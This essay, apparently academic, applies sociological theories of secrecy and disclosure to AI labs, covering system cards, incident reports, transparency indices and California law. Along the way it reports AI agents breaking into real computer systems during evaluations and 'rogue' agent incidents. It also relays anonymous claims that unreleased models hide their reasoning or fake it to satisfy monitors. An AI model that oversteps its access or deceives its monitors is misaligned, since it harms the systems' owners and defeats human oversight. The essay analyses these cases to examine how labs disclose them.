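The Carella case supported Balmer's boldest claim, that secrecy changes what insiders know, because officials gave up a medical examination to keep the secret. The ignorance of AI labs about their own models has a more ordinary cause. The models produce far more text than anyone can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. The search turned up three break-ins but missed another from January. Staff found that one in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

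Openness still helped with this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same affair. Preparing to show records to an outsider also exposed a gap in the search. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, Anthropic might have taken longer to find its own incidents, although nobody can say how much longer. That is some evidence that secrecy leaves insiders knowing less.

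The evidence about unpublished safety research is harder to interpret. Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told them that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that July in *Reflections on OpenAI* that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. These accounts make it likely that labs hold back useful findings, but they don't establish that avoiding embarrassment is the usual reason. Labs may also leave work unpublished because writing a paper takes time or because some safety research would help attackers.

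Withholding a finding deprives other labs of it and may lead them to repeat the work. The lab that made the finding still has it, so this is restriction in the ordinary sense. Balmer's stronger claim would apply only if researchers chose different questions because they expected to be unable to publish the answers, which is plausible but speculative for now.

Reports from inside the labs became more alarming in late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios story published on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that these had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also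 debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally.

Parts of this account have support beyond anonymous sources. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which is strong evidence that the company's private models are very capable. OpenAI confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Only the unnamed sources claim that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write false reasoning to satisfy their monitors. One researcher also told Mills, as a prediction, that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

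The number of sources is good evidence that many employees are afraid, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people in the same company hear the same rumours and see many of the same results. Galison worried that secrecy leaves insiders too confident in their projects, but here many insiders seem to be the critics. Outsiders can't determine whether their alarm is justified without access to the models.

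Internal deployment could nevertheless leave the labs themselves knowing less about their models. The staged release of GPT-2 was meant to let OpenAI see how people used a smaller model before it released a larger one. A company that keeps a model to itself learns only from its own staff and the testers it invites, who may be better at finding faults than ordinary customers but are far fewer. Whether this loss outweighs the danger of release depends on the model, and no one seems to have measured it.

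### Companies are not states

AI companies find it much harder than governments to keep their staff quiet. A Porton Down scientist who told a newspaper about the Carella would have risked prosecution under the Official Secrets Act, and fuller accounts of the incident took half a century to appear. Jacob Coxon issued a public warning the same day he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who was still leading Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct.

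This kind of secret fits Simmel's account of secrecy. It concerns what people believe rather than how a machine works, and keeping it changes the relationship between those who share it and everyone else. So secrecy as practice describes the labs well here, even though the secret didn't last. The labs may still have lasting secrets, since staff who speak out about their fears may say nothing about training methods.

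Rivals also limit what a company can achieve by withholding a model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from test scores that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap to the labs' unreleased models must be larger. If a company declares an ability too dangerous to share, it can withhold that ability only until someone else publishes a model that has it. Britain could at least agree with its allies on when to declassify VX. An AI lab has little influence over a competitor abroad, and competition gives it a reason to keep building despite its own doubts. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies continue to build these systems partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors.

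Legislators are also in a different position when they question AI labs. The MPs who asked about VX questioned a minister who could cite the defence of the realm. In August 2026 dozens of members of the US Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses. Rep. Greg Casar, who led them, complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company had told them enough. The result was similar, but Congress can pass a law compelling a company to answer, and the company has no official secrecy of its own to invoke.

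These differences mostly affect how long secrets last and who can challenge them. They are less of a problem for Balmer's claim that secrecy is a set of social arrangements that people have to keep repairing. If anything, the labs have more repairing to do than the Admiralty did, because they have to select testers, reassure partners and answer former employees. His claim that secrecy changes the knowledge itself has much weaker support at the labs, partly because of the evidence available. Balmer could read what British officials wrote to one another while they decided what to hide. The closest equivalent for an AI lab is the Medicare papers, which mainly record the Australian government's deliberations. OpenAI's internal discussions in the 29 days before it wrote to that government would be a better test of his argument than anything the company has said since.

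## Rappert on disclosure, and what AI companies publish

Unlike Balmer, who studied secrets through papers that officials left behind, Rappert sat in meetings where people were still keeping them. *Making Silence Matter* (Rappert, 2010) draws on his five years of involvement in international arms control, during which he took part in open and closed meetings about codes of conduct meant to stop the life sciences from contributing to new weapons. His experience suggests that disclosure is often part of how people keep secrets. This matters for AI labs, which publish hundreds of pages about their models while keeping much about them confidential.

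### Keeping secrets by telling them

People usually keep a secret by telling some people and not others, and they often let everyone else know that there is something to tell. At one meeting, someone responded to an academic's presentation by saying that on intelligence matters "there are those that know and those that speculate". The reply contained no evidence, but it was hard to answer because the academic couldn't check what the other person knew. That person may well have known more, but the reply would have worked equally well as a bluff.

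Anyone with inside knowledge of an AI lab can argue in this way, whichever side they are on. A company can tell a critic that its unpublished tests are reassuring. The employees who told Mills that unreleased models were hard to control were also asking outsiders to trust evidence they couldn't see.

Many policy meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. Rappert found the rule surprisingly vague about, for instance, whether participants may identify themselves as the source of their own remarks. He writes that anyone who attends ten such events is likely to hear ten versions of the rule, yet almost nobody but him raised doubts about its meaning. What reached the public record seems to have depended more on habit than on the rule's wording. In conversation, participants told outsiders who had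 said what, but in all his reading on arms control, Rappert couldn't recall one written statement attributed to a meeting held under the rule.

Rappert (2015), in *Sensing Absence*, the opening chapter of the book he edited with Balmer, develops a more general account based on absence, his term for what is missing from view. Absence has meaning only in relation to what people can see or expect to see. Someone who complains that a topic is missing from the ten o'clock news assumes that it belongs there. Rappert therefore breaks the question "What is absent?" into narrower ones: absent for whom, when, in what manner and by which practices? Disclosure also creates absences, because every description leaves something out.

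When people know that some material is being withheld, they can also find the visible material more impressive. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and some people assumed that the government was prudently holding back more. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles, so the evidence they imagined was much stronger than the real evidence. Rappert adds that when a company openly withholds data, people may infer that it has more expertise than it shows.

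Every description leaves something out, and a list of omissions could go on forever. Rappert's questions are worth asking when they reveal an omission that would change a reader's conclusions.

### Project Coast after its exposure

Project Coast was apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological warfare programme. It ran from 1981 to 1995 behind a network of front companies, and its products included peppermint chocolates containing cyanide and umbrellas that released poison. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, held public hearings about the programme in 1998. A court then tried Wouter Basson, the programme's long-time head, on 67 charges of fraud, murder and drug offences, and acquitted him of them all in 2002. A professional council found him guilty of unethical conduct in 2013.

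Rappert, Smith and Gould argue in *Opening Spaces through Exhibiting Absences* that the terms of each investigation limited what it could establish, even though this was a thorough exposure by most standards. The court considered only the charges against Basson, so it didn't examine the development of an anti-fertility vaccine for use against black women, which the commission had discussed. The commission's investigators had to ask the military archives for particular documents without knowing which ones existed. The focus on Basson arguably also drew attention away from other leaders and from the staff who did routine work.

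Much of the best evidence turned up by chance. In January 1997 narcotics detectives caught Basson handing over 1,040 capsules of Ecstasy in a car park. The operation led them to an associate's home, and they eventually recovered four steel trunks containing more drugs and hundreds of sensitive documents.

The African National Congress (ANC) government that took power in 1994 also warned against publicising the details, although the programme had targeted ANC members. It had good reason to, since the details could help others make the weapons. But Rappert and colleagues write that the government had to protect "the secret that it did not know", because it knew only what Basson and his colleagues had told it.

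The programme's technical records are an extreme example. Its managers decided to copy them onto CD-ROMs and destroy the paper versions. They put the discs in a small safe inside a huge one, and divided the keys and combinations among the president and two officers. Journalists and the commission assumed the discs held something profoundly important. A later review found little more than published literature on chemical and biological warfare. In 2013 a senior member of the military still didn't want to mention the discs on the record.

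The discs are good evidence for secrecy as practice, because the precautions made them important even though their contents were not. They are equally good evidence for the value of disclosure, because someone settled the question by looking at them.

The Trench's *Impunity through knowledge management* reviews *The Dis-eases of Secrecy*, Rappert and Chandré Gould's book on the programme's legacy. Managers had told participants only what they needed to know, so participants could ignore their suspicions at the time and plead ignorance later. The commission's offer of amnesty in return for confession led some people to exaggerate their part, and nobody had a complete enough picture to correct them. Rappert and Gould also asked whether South Africa might revise its official declaration about past biological weapons work. Officials rejected the idea, and the British funders of the research strongly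 encouraged the two to drop it.

This outcome fits the sociologist Stampnitzky's distinction between exposure, which makes information public, and revelation, a collective recognition that what is publicly known has changed significantly. Project Coast had a great deal of exposure, but Gould found no account of it at Freedom Park or the Apartheid Museum, two of the country's main sites of memory. She thinks this is partly because the story has few identifiable victims to tell it.

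In *Revelations*, Rappert (2025) moves from secrets to claims of uncovering in general, including tabloid headlines and scientific discoveries. He argues that people who reveal something can treat the truth as both publicly demonstrable and beyond simple verification. AI companies can do the same in their safety reports. Anyone can read a published test score, but few people outside the company can repeat the test under the same conditions, and nobody outside can if the model is unreleased.

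### Reading a system card

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Rappert doesn't seem to have written about system cards, but his questions apply to them easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a good example because Anthropic revised it on 11 June, two days after publishing it.

The card is very detailed about how the models behave. One revision corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 performed best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". But Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI summary. Readers can therefore learn much more about what the models did in tests than about why they did it.

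In the first version of the card, Anthropic also described safeguards that made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier AI models, for example by building the systems used to train them. Unusually, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", whereas users could see when Anthropic's other safeguards, such as those for biology and cybersecurity, had affected an answer. A reader quoted the passage on release day in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*.

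The question "Absent for whom?" matters here because the disclosure informed customers about Anthropic's policy but made them less certain about individual answers. The card told its readers that the safeguards existed, but customers could not tell when one was operating. A customer who knew about the safeguards and got a poor answer about training a model had to consider whether it was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate limit.

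The question "when?" matters too, because the arrangement didn't last. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the card, the revised safeguard passes such requests to one of the company's Opus models. It no longer differs in nature from the other safeguards, so users can presumably see it. The timing is consistent with readers having pushed Anthropic into the change, but doesn't prove it. Either way, outsiders could object only because the company had disclosed what it was doing. Anthropic also disclosed that it had removed a footnote about models with the earlier safeguards.

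Readers can also miss things in a document because it is long. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives its length as more than 200 pages and also recommends a separate risk report from August. Such cards had become so frequent that the reviewer concentrated on what had changed. This is sensible, but a reader who does it can easily miss an omission repeated in every card. Rappert and colleagues describe a similar problem with Project Coast, where many familiar stories made some matters harder to see.

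OpenAI also revised its safety claims after publication. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Its shorter public summary, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve and still be unreliable. However, the comparison is easier to remember than the caveat, which should affect how much anyone trusts the model.

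### Incidents, scores and laws

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Publishing them is much better than silence, because other labs can look for the same failures. But these are only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and outsiders can't work out a rate without knowing how many runs it searched and what it counted as misbehaviour. The agents may have behaved worse in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched those months more carefully, or it may still have been investigating later cases. A company that looked harder would also have a longer list, so comparing companies by the length of their lists would make the most careful ones look worse.

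The Foundation Model Transparency Index is meant to avoid this problem by asking every company the same questions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, covering how each company built its flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The largest American labs scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

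The fall from 58 to 40 illustrates Rappert's point that absence depends on expectations. The researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies, so part of the drop may reflect a stricter test or a different sample. The index isn't arbitrary, since anyone can read the indicators and dispute them. A more serious limitation is that it measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the model is safe, so IBM's score of 95 is little evidence of how a frontier lab handles a dangerous model.

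California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Rappert recommends a similar technique to researchers, who usually delete confidential details without trace. He suggests blacking them out instead, so that readers can see where something is missing.

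SB 53 is less helpful for accidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An agent that breaks into a government statistics portal without hurting anyone would probably not qualify. Labs could comply fully with the law without reporting most of the incidents that worried people in 2026.

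Internal deployment is even harder to observe, because a lab that keeps a model to itself has no public release to report on. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies share critical information about internal deployment with selected outsiders. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. If we view secrecy as restriction, this is a reasonable compromise between oversight and security, but its value depends on whether the officials who receive the summaries can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

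In December 2025, xAI sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Training data could plausibly contain trade secrets, since choosing good data is expensive and a rival could copy the choice. But a company that says its data are too valuable to describe is also advertising them, much as Rappert would expect. Unlike the academic at the arms-control meeting, a judge can demand to see the secret in private before accepting that it exists.

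### How much disclosure is enough

A regulator might reasonably find Rappert's approach frustrating. If every disclosure creates new absences, no company could ever disclose enough, and one that published 200 pages would look no better than one that published nothing. His approach also doesn't include a way to judge which omissions matter most.

Rappert (2019) partly answers this in *Leaky Revelations*, which examines how newspapers presented the American military records that WikiLeaks released in 2010. *The Guardian* used the Iraq records, which listed 109,032 deaths, to map "every death". The records covered only deaths directly caused by violence involving the occupying forces, and left out people who died because the war had cut off clean water or medical care. A 2006 study in *The Lancet* estimated that over 650,000 more Iraqis had died than would have without the invasion.

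Rappert argues that nobody could say which disclosure would have been adequate without saying what the number was for. Judging the morality of particular attacks requires different figures than planning reconstruction does. His approach doesn't set a standard for disclosure, but it shows that a standard needs a stated purpose. An incident report meant to let other labs check for the same failure needs technical detail but perhaps not the victim's name. A report meant to let victims protect themselves needs to reach them quickly, and the technical detail can be published later.

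Once someone has stated a purpose, disclosure can reduce ignorance. People know far more about Project Coast than they would have without the hearings, the trial and the four trunks. Readers of the Fable 5 card learned about a safeguard they might never have detected by using the model. This is compatible with Rappert's finding that disclosure leaves gaps, which are usually less dangerous when people know about them.

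Confidential audits can reduce ignorance further, because an auditor can examine material that would be dangerous to publish. While preparing transcripts for METR, for example, Anthropic found the break-in that its own search had missed. But the auditor then joins "those that know", and everyone else has to take its word. That is still better than taking the company's word, provided that the auditor doesn't depend on the company for future work. An auditor could also publish what it asked to see and what the company refused to show, which would reveal few technical secrets.

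### Studying companies without their archives

Balmer's sources exist because the British state kept its papers and eventually released them. Private companies have no similar obligation to open their files after a few decades, so people who study AI labs rely on interviews, leaks, and the companies' own reports about themselves. State records also have gaps, as the Admiralty's burned signals and the trunks in South Africa show, but historians at least have some right to request those records.

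Each substitute distorts the picture differently. Companies choose what to put in their reports. Leaks tend to come from people who are unhappy enough to take the risk, and they can be incomplete even when they are large. Rappert notes that the 250,000 WikiLeaks cables included nothing classified as top secret or above. Interviewees usually want anonymity, which protects them but makes their claims harder to test. Rappert cites the researcher Walford's warning that doubtful generalisations can survive unchallenged when nobody can identify the people or places behind them. That warning applies to claims such as "employees at AI labs are afraid".

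Lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries can force a company to release internal documents, including embarrassing ones. But they produce only what the case requires, and Basson's trial shows how much a court can properly leave out. Researchers could also negotiate access to a lab, though they would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement and then keep the lab's secrets themselves.

The problem gets worse over time because the records may not survive. The Admiralty's file on the Carella still existed half a century later, but SB 53 requires a company to keep the unredacted versions of its published safety documents for only five years. The requirement doesn't cover most of the e-mails in which staff decided what to redact.
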